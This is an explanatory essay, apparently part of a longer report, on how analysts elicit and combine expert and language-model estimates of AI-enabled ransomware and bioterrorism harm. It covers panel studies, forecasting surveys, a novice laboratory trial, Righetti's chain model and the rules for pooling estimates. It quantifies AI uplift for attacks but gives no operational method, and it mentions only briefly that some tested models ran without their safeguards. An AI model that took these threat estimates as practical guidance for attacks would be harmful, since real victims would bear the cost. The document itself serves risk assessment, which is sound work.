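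Experts at the workshop also asked how well the company defended itself, how skilled the average gang was with language models, and how long the gang had. It was unclear whether the model had to solve the puzzle once or every time, and whether it could have several attempts. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were answering with different assumptions. The nine-out-of-ten rule in the later method paper defines "solve", and the longer scenarios in the December study specify much of the rest.

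Seven and a half minutes is also very little time to judge an unfamiliar technical problem. One expert found the fourth puzzle very impressive but admitted not understanding every stage of it. Two thought they might be overrating the hardest puzzle, one of them because of poor skills in Java, the programming language it uses. A task looks harder to someone who couldn't do it, so an expert's own weaknesses can raise the estimate.

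### Nine experts and a whole scenario

For the December 2025 study, Murray and colleagues asked a panel about every part of the ransomware scenario that they expected AI to change significantly. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. To save the panel's time, the team left out any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time without AI, and kept the baseline value for it. That left ten values. Six were probabilities: getting in, running malicious software, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network, encrypting the systems and getting the victim to pay. Four were quantities: the number of gangs, the attempts each makes in a year, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery.

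With five tasks for each value, every expert had to answer 50 questions, giving four numbers and a written reason for each. That makes 200 numbers in each of the two rounds. The experts worked in their own time and met online between rounds for a discussion led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The team used a human panel only for this scenario, and used language models as simulated experts for the other eight.

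The nine experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues point out that this could simply be because a probability can't go above 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit. The panel estimated five steps of the attack itself, and without AI the chances of passing them range from 50% to 80%. If AI made all five certain, the chance that the whole attack succeeds would rise from a baseline of 6.4% to 59%, about nine times as high. An expert's estimate of the number of gangs has no such limit and could be twenty times the baseline.

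Experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, when they assumed a model could solve harder tasks. Their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same from the easiest task to the hardest.

The pilot gives reason to doubt that the steady spread shows experts can estimate probabilities reliably even for very capable models. Experts in the pilot were also estimating a probability, but their individual answers were within five points of one another for the easiest puzzle and up to 37 points apart for the hardest. The step in the pilot had a baseline of 25%, which left plenty of room for higher estimates, whereas experts in the December study who expected AI to help a great deal soon reached the upper limit.

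The team used the panel's answers to simulate total harm, and the results had a long upper tail. The mean was above the 75th percentile, so the expected harm depended heavily on a minority of very high values. The tail grew heavier as the assumed capability rose. A threshold for future models therefore depends on the part of the estimate that the panel was least sure about.

### How the experts handled their own uncertainty

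An expert who knows that most of the panel disagrees with them has a reason to be less certain. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group average also gave wider ranges. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if distance and width rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.38, but individual experts ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. For experts at the low end, the width of the range was almost unrelated to the distance from the average. The test measures consistency within the panel, so an expert could pass it even if the whole panel was wrong.

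Two sets of answers looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a value at a third of its baseline, which implies that the criminals would do much worse with AI. The team suspected that this expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave identical estimates for all five tasks connected with one value, and may have judged the tasks irrelevant or been tired after dozens of similar questions.

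### What they disagreed about

The written reasons are more informative than the spread because they show which facts would settle the argument. On the number of gangs, some experts said that the barrier to entering the ransomware business is getting accepted by one of the groups that supply the software, not a lack of technical skill. LockBit, once the largest of these groups, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Other experts expected newcomers to do without a supplier and adapt old ransomware code that anyone can download. The reply was that victims take a threat seriously when it comes from a group whose name they recognise.

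The panel agreed that a capable model could take over the most time-consuming technical work. Its members were less sure that gangs would use the time saved to attempt attacks on more firms, since more attacks bring more attention from the police.

The estimated chance of getting into the network stayed flat over the easier tasks, jumped, and then levelled off. The harder BountyBench tasks consist of exploiting software flaws, which is what this step requires, so a model that could do them might bring the chance of entry close to 100%. But some experts thought a task about web servers might be more informative than a supposedly harder one, because this gang attacks web applications.

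The probability that the victim pays was one of those the experts disagreed about most. Cybench has no tasks that resemble negotiating a ransom, so they had to decide whether a model that is very good at security puzzles would also be good at persuasion. This was a fair assumption for earlier models, because most of their abilities came from the same broad training on text and improved together. Developers now also train models heavily on problems with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, which can make a model much better at those problems without making its writing more persuasive. Other experts doubted that AI would help much here, because companies follow their own policies on whether to pay, and law enforcement has professional negotiators far better than an AI model.

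### The inference gap

In their report on the pilot, Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and its real-world consequences, which experts have to bridge by judgement. The two groups in the pilot agreed about the baseline and had the same description of each puzzle, but still ended up 34 points apart. Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter, rather than from having too few. They see little point in building more security puzzles of the same kind.

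The gap is much wider for some values than for others. In the December study, the team tied the size of the ransom to Cybench because it includes cryptography puzzles, and good encryption might give a gang more leverage in negotiations. They concede that the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. An expert can still supply a number for each of the five tasks, and the result looks just as precise as the estimates for breaking in.

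Analysts also have trouble assigning a real model to a single level, because models don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty. BountyBench has no human solving times, so the team had a language model rank its 47 tasks by difficulty and asked a security expert to check part of the ranking. The best result they knew of came from OpenAI's o3 model, which solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks to get 113, then added ranks from the easiest task upward, stopping before the total passed 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated o3 as a model that could do the 14 easiest tasks, although it had failed 12 of those and solved three much harder ones. It also had three attempts at each task, while the experts were picturing a model that almost never fails.

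The human panel had considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the team had to choose the hardest of the five that ranked no higher than 14. They picked a flaw in the program LibreChat, but they rank this task 13th in their explanation and 16th in their list of tasks. If 16th is correct, their rule would have led to the task ranked third, and the panel's estimate for late-2025 models is probably too high.

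### Ways to narrow it

The most direct remedy is a test that looks more like the real step. BountyBench moves in this direction by using real flaws in real software, and the panel's estimates rose more steeply from its easiest task to its hardest than they did for Cybench. The experts may have found BountyBench more relevant, but its five tasks may also cover a wider range of difficulty, which would produce the same pattern. Murray and colleagues don't claim to know which explanation is right.

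A human uplift trial goes further by counting how many people complete the step with an AI model and how many complete it without one. For the 42-minute puzzle in the pilot, the higher group expected attackers to succeed 42% of the time and the lower group 28%. To tell those two rates apart by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 90 attempts with AI help, made by participants about as skilled as the criminals in the scenario. That is expensive for one step at one level of ability, but it could show which group's estimate was more accurate.

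Trials can't replace the panel. In the method paper, Murray and colleagues note that a trial's results apply to one model and soon go out of date. Some trials are impossible, since nobody can recruit a top state espionage unit and watch it attack a weapons manufacturer with and without AI. A company that wants to set its threshold early also has to know about models that don't exist yet, which a trial can't include. Trials are most useful as checks on the lower part of the scale, where models exist and a trial can show that experts' estimates are wrong.

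Analysts could also combine tests that have different weaknesses. Good results on both isolated puzzles and a long exercise on a simulated network are stronger evidence than either result alone, because the two tests are unlikely to share the same flaws. But combining tests requires more questions. Two benchmarks with five levels each give 25 combinations for every value, so the ransomware panel would have had 250 questions per round instead of 50. The December study therefore used only one benchmark for each value.

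The remaining suggestion is to study why the experts disagreed. The group with lower estimates in the pilot believed that success at isolated puzzles is weak evidence of success in a real network. Researchers can test that belief without involving criminals, by checking whether the models that score best on puzzles also do best in realistic exercises. If they do, the group with lower estimates should raise them, and if not, the group with higher estimates has to explain why it gives the puzzles so much weight.

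## Asking directly how a test result changes the chance of catastrophe

The ransomware panel estimated separate parts of an attack, which analysts then multiplied. Analysts can instead ask each expert directly how likely a catastrophe would be in a given year if a model achieved a particular test result, such as outscoring virologists on questions about laboratory work. The answer is a conditional probability, written P(catastrophe | test result). Each expert also estimates the probability without assuming that result, so that analysts can compare the two.

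### The 2025 biorisk study

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues put this kind of question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either deliberately or through a laboratory accident. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

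The participants considered thirteen scenarios about what language models could do, each tied to a test run in the first quarter of 2026. In one, a model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments. In another, a model does well on long written questions about creating biological threats.

The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% with no assumption about AI, and at 1.5% if a model matched the best virology team. These risks correspond to about one epidemic every 330 years and one every 67 years. Some of the other scenarios raised the risk by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, an extra 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. The true figure could be many times higher,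 because the question specified only a minimum death toll.

Strictly, the 1.2 points are not uplift, because if a model matches the best virologists by early 2026, AI has probably advanced quickly in other ways too, and an expert's 1.5% may include the danger from all of them. Analysts can reduce this problem by specifying more of the background. In one trial description that Righetti reproduces, forecasters must assume that the model can't replace a top machine-learning engineer. But no description can hold everything else constant, so a company that treats the whole 1.2 points as the effect of one ability will probably set its threshold for that ability too low.

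The experts also estimated how much two safeguards would reduce the risk. Under the first, AI companies would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Under the second, the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% without these safeguards and 0.4% with both. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but nobody had tested whether they would work that well.

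### Abilities that arrived early

Most experts expected the abilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Williams and colleagues then had virologists take the test and found that in April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an account of the test, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8%. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks models have probably also met the condition about long written questions.

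An expert who holds both median views, a 0.3% chance of catastrophe overall and a 1.5% chance if a model passes the virology test, must think the chance of a pass is at most 20%. If it were higher, the cases where a model passes would alone contribute more than 0.2 × 1.5%, or 0.3%, which is more than the expert's overall estimate. Once a model has passed, the same expert should raise the overall estimate to 1.5%.

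Later forecasts suggest that people don't raise their estimate to 1.5% once a model passes the test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed. Their median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. These were not the people who gave the earlier forecasts, and some may have counted on safeguards or not known about o3. Others may have decided that a test a model could pass so soon was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought. If so, a threshold based on the 1.5% would rest on an estimate that experts abandon once a model reaches the threshold.

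### A trial in the laboratory

The 77 forecasters in the later survey also predicted the result of an experiment. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks with very little instruction. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research, all of which are involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned the novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025, some of which ran without their biosecurity safeguards.

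| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share completing all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but Active Site found no significant difference. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest from the result. However, with only about five successes in one group and four in the other, the trial would probably have missed even a real doubling. The models tested are also well over a year old now.

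Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked what a future trial would imply. The median forecast for the outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of novices with language models succeeded and 5% of the others did, and 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded.

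### From capable people to expected deaths

Luca Righetti of GovAI, who also worked on the 2025 forecasting study, approached the same danger through a chain of estimates. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers only "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without a state or terrorist organisation, who make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six quantities:

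expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with enough education and money to try. L is the share of these people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, and O is the share of those who would also get past obstacles such as DNA screening and the police. R is the chance that such a person tries in a given year. E is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

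Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In a three-month trial, it raises the share of science graduates who can make influenza virus by 10 percentage points, and it helps graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security specialists judges satisfactory. The table gives Righetti's central values, with an arrow where AI changes them.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Other people |
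|---|---|---|---|
| A, number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O, would get past the obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, would try, per million per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

Without AI, about 20,000 PhDs, 52,000 graduates and 52,000 others could carry out an attack. Multiplying each group by its R and adding the results gives 0.0081 attempts a year, or about one every 120 years. With E at 20%, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.16%, and with D at 2.5 million, the expected harm is about 4,000 deaths a year. With AI, more than 1.1 million people could carry out an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic is 1.1%, and the expected harm is about 28,000 deaths a year.

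Righetti's own totals, 2,000 and 14,000 deaths, are medians from simulations in which every input varies across a range. The difference of 12,000 deaths comes to about $100 billion a year at $8.75 million per life. But expected harm is a mean, and a small chance of enormous losses pulls the mean above the median. The simulated baseline has a 90% range of 146 to 35,000 deaths. If the values follow a lognormal curve, which is a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, their mean is about 9,000, so comparing Righetti's medians with a risk budget would understate the harm roughly fourfold.

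The evidence is much stronger for some inputs than for others. Education statistics support A, and records of natural epidemics support D. Righetti estimated R at 0.01 attempts per million people a year from cases of people seeking biological weapons, and at 0.1 from plots to assassinate American presidents. The range for graduates still spans a factor of 100. For E, Righetti multiplied a 40% chance that some known virus could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it then spreads, and rounded the result up from 16% to 20%.

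The trial would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise in graduates' success from 1% to 11%. On the central values, each percentage point adds about 780 expected deaths a year, so the ten-point rise accounts for about 7,800 of the full increase of about 24,000. The remaining two-thirds or so depends on Righetti's reasonable assumptions that AI would also help PhDs and people without science degrees, and that more people would try once success looked more likely. The attack-planning test adds nothing to the estimate by itself. Righetti leaves O unchanged because the extra people who could now make a virus would be less able than those who can today, which roughly offsets the help they would get with planning.

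For a scenario in which AI could also find viruses more likely to cause an epidemic, Righetti raises E to 30% and D to 10 million, which increases the median to about 52,000 deaths a year.

### The case for each way of asking

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has argued against SaferAI's step-by-step method because he expects experts to predict the harm better if analysts ask about it directly, especially when the experts know more about the model than just its benchmark scores. Multiplying the numbers of attackers and attempts by success rates and losses leaves out effects that could change the answer completely. Criminals may rush into an attack that pays well, companies that lose money will improve their defences, the easiest victims may already have been robbed, and governments may step in. An expert who estimates the total harm directly can allow for these effects. Roger would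 still have experts explain their reasoning so that others can check it.

Jakub Kryś of SaferAI replies that experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. Given a broad question, two experts may picture different attacks, and analysts can't tell whether the experts disagree about the facts or are answering different questions. Estimating each step separately also shows where the risk comes from, which a company needs to know when choosing safeguards. Kryś cites a standard textbook on eliciting probabilities, which supports breaking questions up with studies from 1988 to 1996. Kryś concedes that these studies are old and may not apply to models like SaferAI's, and that any accuracy experts gain on each step may be lost when analysts combine the steps.

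Kryś adds that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Roger replies, convincingly, that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree with how the analysts combined the steps, and that asking only about the steps hides this disagreement.

Active Site's trial complicates Kryś's main argument because it shows that forecasters can be wrong even about a question that is easy to reason about. They were asked a narrow question with clear conditions, which was how many novices would complete three tasks. The median forecast for the group with language models was five times too high, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate. But the forecasters learned of their error within months, whereas nobody can check a forecast of 0.3% for a single year. An analyst who uses a chain of estimates can also replace one that a trial contradicts and keep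 the rest.

Roger's point about information is separate from how the question is asked. Kryś accepts that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main weakness of SaferAI's method, and SaferAI is working to add realistic network exercises, transcripts and incident records. Analysts could show all of these to experts who answer step by step.

The closest thing to a comparison so far comes from Righetti's reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters. They estimated the parts of the model, saw the total their answers implied, and then gave an overall judgement that could differ from it. Several reviewers' judgements did differ, but for the group as a whole the two were close. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft estimates and had just seen their own totals, so their overall judgements are weak evidence of what they would have answered unprompted. One wrote, "I lose track of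 what I think as I work through", and another could not separate success in the laboratory from success outside it.

The 2025 forecasting study is a somewhat more independent check, because its participants had not seen Righetti's model. In the closest matching scenario, their estimate rose from 0.3% to about 2%, while Righetti's rose from 0.15% to 1.05%, so both increased about sevenfold. The match is encouraging, but the two estimates cover different events, since the survey included accidents and counted only larger epidemics. Righetti also took some inputs from the survey, though without knowing its median baseline estimate.

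### How errors combine along a chain

Suppose that a chain has six quantities, like Righetti's, and that a typical estimate of each is too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are unrelated, some cancel out, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√6, or about 5.5. If all six lean the same way, it is wrong by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Between these extremes, the typical error of the product is a factor of

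k^√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where k is the typical error in one quantity (here 2), n is the number of quantities, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together.

Suppose also that experts who estimate the total directly are typically wrong by a factor of ten. The chain is more accurate than they are if its errors are unrelated, but less accurate once ρ exceeds about 0.17. One person's errors could easily reach that weak correlation, because someone who thinks AI is overrated will tend to give low answers at every step. Righetti warned reviewers about a related bias, the "multiple-stage fallacy", which includes the mistake of picturing an average attacker at every step. Giving different steps to different experts, which Koessler and colleagues recommend for another reason, should lower the correlation.

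Some errors cancel in the ratio but not in the uplift. If Righetti's R is ten times too low in every group, with and without AI, the risk still rises sevenfold, but the correct uplift is 240,000 deaths a year, not 24,000. A direct forecast that starts from a baseline ten times too low has the same problem.

Roger disputes the formula's assumption that the chain contains everything important. In the invented hospital example, AI added $14 million of harm a year, more than the tolerance allowed. If hospitals responded to the first attacks by improving their defences, and the success rate settled at 6% instead of 8%, the year's harm would be 150 × 0.06 × $2 million, or $18 million. The uplift would then be $8 million, which is within the tolerance, so rejecting the model would have been a mistake even if the experts had judged every step correctly for the day they were asked. A direct estimate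 avoids this mistake only if the expert thinks of the hospitals' response and judges its size well.

### An experiment to decide between them

Kryś would like to use both methods and correct the detailed model against the direct answers, but SaferAI has not had the time or money. Comparing the two sets of answers would show where they differ, but researchers need observable outcomes to find out which is more accurate.

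Researchers could recruit cybersecurity experts and assign them at random to answer directly or step by step. Half of each group would see only a model's benchmark scores, and the other half would also see transcripts and a full description of its capabilities. This would separate the effect of the question format from the effect of the information, two effects that Roger's argument combines. All the experts would predict results that arrive within a year, such as how often teams using the model complete a long attack on a simulated network, or how much companies report losing to a given type of fraud. The simulated attacks would test how well people judge a chain of steps, while the reported losses would also depend on how criminals and defenders react.

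The researchers would need dozens of different outcomes, because even a hundred experts' predictions of the same attack can be checked against only one result. They should score each prediction by the factor it is off by, so that guessing $1 million when the answer is $10 million counts as much as guessing $100 million. If step-by-step answers are more accurate than direct ones on simulated attacks but less accurate on reported losses, Roger is right about the missing effects, and analysts should add those effects to the chain or let experts adjust the total. For epidemics, researchers would have to assume that whichever method predicts common harms better also predicts rare ones better.

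## Combining the estimates of people and language models

Whether experts answer directly or step by step, their separate estimates must be combined into one number to set a threshold. Suppose five experts estimate the yearly probability that criminals with a certain AI model would cause a catastrophe in one scenario. They answer 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, and the company has set a limit of 0.1%. Whether the model is acceptable then depends on the pooling rule, the formula that turns the five answers into one.

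### Mean, median and geometric mean

The arithmetic mean (the sum divided by five) is about 2%, or twenty times the limit. The median, which is the middle answer, is 0.01%, a tenth of the limit. To get the geometric mean, analysts multiply the answers together and take the fifth root:

G = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅)^(1/5) ≈ 0.04%

This is also below the limit. In a similar method, analysts convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), average the results and convert the average back to a probability. For probabilities this small, the two methods give almost the same answer.

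Changing a single answer shows what each rule responds to.

| Pooling rule | All five answers | Without the 10% | With 0.000001% in place of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.02% | 0.03% | 2.02% |
| Median | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Geometric mean | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

One expert's answer accounts for 99% of the mean, and without that expert the model would pass under every rule. Very high and very low answers both shift the geometric mean, and a single answer of zero would make it zero regardless of the other answers.

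Averaging probabilities and averaging their log-odds give nearly the same result in the middle of the scale. For the hardest puzzle in the Cybench pilot, the experts answered 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%. The mean is 58%, and averaging the log-odds gives 59%. The median is 70%, because three of the five experts answered 70% or more.

### The case for each rule

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out when each of several rules gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several pictures of the world is true and each expert's answer is the probability under one of those pictures. The overall probability is then the average of the experts' answers, weighted by the chance that each picture is true. With five equally likely pictures, the result is 2%. Even if an analyst gives the most worried expert's estimate of 10% only a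 1% chance of being right, that estimate alone adds 0.01 × 10%, or 0.1%, which uses up the whole limit.

The mean also suits calculations of expected harm. If a catastrophe would do a fixed amount of damage, multiplying that damage by the experts' mean probability gives the average of their expected harms. The median or geometric mean of the probabilities generally gives a different figure, which is much lower for these five answers.

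Mistakes about small probabilities tend to pull the mean upward. An expert who misreads a question can raise an answer of 0.01% by many percentage points, but can lower it by at most 0.01 of a percentage point. The median protects against such mistakes, but it can also hide a well-founded warning. If the two highest of the five experts both answered 90%, the median would still be 0.01%.

The geometric mean suits experts who think in orders of magnitude. An expert who answers 0.001% when a colleague answers 0.1% is making a strong claim, and may know of an obstacle that the colleague has missed. The arithmetic mean gives little weight to how low the first answer is. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents sensitivity to such low answers as an advantage of logarithmic pooling (averaging log-odds), and *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets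 the method as averaging the strength of the experts' evidence.

None of the three rules can produce a result above the highest answer, though sometimes the correct result is higher. Suppose two experts start from a base rate of 0.1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises the estimate to 1%. Every average of their answers is 1%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about ten, so both together multiply them by about a hundred. Tammet and colleagues give the formula for this case:

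combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π) / π

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds from each expert and π is the shared base rate. The result here is a probability of about 9%. If both experts had read the same report, 1% would be correct.

Forecasters sometimes allow for independent evidence by "extremizing", which means multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than one. This improved scores in forecasting tournaments, but it pushes every estimate away from 50%. With a multiplier of 1.5, the 1% in this example would fall to 0.1%, even though it should rise to 9%. Analysts shouldn't extremize estimates of rare harms unless they know the base rate the experts started from.

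For a limit on expected harm, the mean is the most defensible of the three averages, provided analysts first check that the high answers don't result from misreadings. They should also publish the individual answers, since four of the five experts would have approved the model.

### Weighting experts by test questions

All three rules give the experts equal weight. Roger Cooke's classical model, developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions from their own field. The analysts know the answers, or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a median, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low.

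Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers below the range, 45% in its lower half, 45% in its upper half and 5% above it. The analysts count how many fall in each part and calculate

T = 2 × Σ nₖ ln(nₖ / eₖ)

where nₖ is the number of true answers in part k and eₖ is the number expected there. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. The analysts multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and the product is the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight at all.

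Suppose one expert answers ten test questions and the true answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the four parts. That expert's calibration score is 0.83. An overconfident expert with counts of 1, 3, 2 and 4 scores 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 130 times the weight of the second. Suppose also that the expert who answered 10% about the catastrophe did as badly on the test as the second, while the other four did as well as the first. Weighting the answers this way lowers their mean from 2% to 0.05%, so the model passes instead of failing, even though the test questions were about other subjects.

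Experts are worth testing because fewer than a third of those in 33 studies were statistically accurate, as *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* (Colson and Cooke) reports. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) weighted experts by their performance on 80% of each study's test questions, then scored the combined answers on the rest. These performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed a larger set of 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

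Cooke co-wrote both comparisons. Performance weights did better on a score that multiplies accuracy by narrowness, and their advantage came from narrower ranges. On accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights (a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5). A regulator worried about the upper end of a range gains less from narrowness than someone who needs a good central estimate.

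Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to luck. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and found that chance could not produce gaps as large as the real ones. So some experts do make better estimates than others, but a short test may not identify them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

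Related test questions make the problem worse. For example, an expert asked about last year's ransomware losses in ten countries would guess too high on all ten if police had just shut down the largest gang and the expert hadn't expected it. The expert would then look badly calibrated because of one surprise. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) used simulations to show that a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts could reject up to 68% when the questions shared a common cause. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

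The most serious objection to performance weights for AI risk is that the test questions may not resemble the harm. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises early validation work for testing the weights on the same questions used to set them. Holding back 20% of the questions for testing answers that criticism, but those questions are still the same kind as the rest. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, note that the evidence for performance weights comes from measurable quantities, such as prices, and that probabilities of events need far more test questions.

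A ransomware panel could reasonably be tested on reported attacks and recovery costs, which are close to some of the values it has to estimate. A biology panel has no comparable test questions, because knowing how many laboratories work with a virus doesn't show that someone can judge how many novices would succeed in growing it with an AI model's help. No practical test contains enough one-in-ten-thousand events to score anyone's estimates of how likely they are.

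Hanea and colleagues tried weighting experts without test questions, based for example on how well they explained themselves and how willing they were to change their minds. Most of these weightings beat the simple average and the median, though most performed similarly. For the December 2025 cyber study, Murray and colleagues gave their nine experts equal weight.

### Carrying ranges through a risk model

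Each of those nine experts gave a range and a confidence level as well as a best guess, and the ranges have to survive the multiplication. Murray and colleagues first fitted a curve to every answer. For probabilities they used beta curves, which stay between 0 and 1 and can lean either way. For quantities they used PERT curves, which run from a minimum a to a maximum b and peak at the best guess m. The mean of a PERT curve is

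μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

The team's best guess for the number of ransomware gangs was ten, with a plausible range of one to 40. If one and 40 were the absolute limits, the PERT mean would be 13.5. An analyst who multiplied the best guesses together would therefore underestimate the mean number of gangs by about a quarter, and would similarly underestimate other quantities with long upper tails.

A computer then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces a difficult calculation with many random draws. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for the year's harm. After many runs, the average of these figures is the expected harm, and their spread shows how uncertain the panel is. Because each expert is equally likely to be picked, the average is the arithmetic mean of the experts'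 expected harms. Picking experts this way is therefore a choice of pooling rule, even if nobody discusses it.

Drawing every value in a run from the same expert keeps each person's views together. Suppose one expert thinks that AI changes nothing, while another thinks that it triples the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, their chance of success and the damage per success. The first expects the baseline harm and the second expects 81 times as much, so the average is 41 times the baseline. Averaging each quantity first would double all four, which neither expert expects, and give only 16 times the baseline.

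Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is a common but bad shortcut. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts whose ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and excludes everything that either expert thought likely. Averaging the whole probability curves keeps both possibilities. In one exercise for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but the middle value of their combined curve was close to 200.

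A simulation adds no knowledge about the world. A million runs still reflect nine people's opinions, and if their ranges are too narrow, the final range will probably be too narrow as well.

### Simulated experts in the cyber study

Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine scenarios, far more than a human panel could supply. They asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five invented cybersecurity experts ("personas") with different backgrounds. Before answering, the model had to break each benchmark task into steps and judge their difficulty. Each persona answered only once, because showing the personas one another's estimates and asking again had made little difference in early trials.

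Both people and simulated experts answered questions about the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were often lower, by up to 70%. If their estimates of the number of gangs, the attempts per gang and the damage per success were all 70% lower than the human panel's, expected harm would be 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure. In the full simulations, the human panel's estimate of the increase in harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated panel's.

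Nobody knows which panel was closer to the truth, but the team accepts that its totals for the other eight scenarios, which had no human panel, may be too low. A company that relied on those totals might set its capability thresholds too high. One cybersecurity expert checked the simulated values for implausible ones, a review that would catch an absurd figure more easily than a consistent bias.

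The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did, and the width of their ranges was less consistently related to how far their estimates were from the group's. They sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task, although they had been told that the attacker's AI could also do all the easier tasks. The human experts did this less often, perhaps because they saw all the tasks together and felt that their estimates should rise with difficulty.

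### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi*, first released in February 2026, uses language models for every role in the process. Five personas answer separately and give reasons, another model summarises the arguments without attributing them, and the personas answer again. Lorenz and Fritz work at CISPA, a German computer security centre, and Fritz was also an author of the December cyber study.

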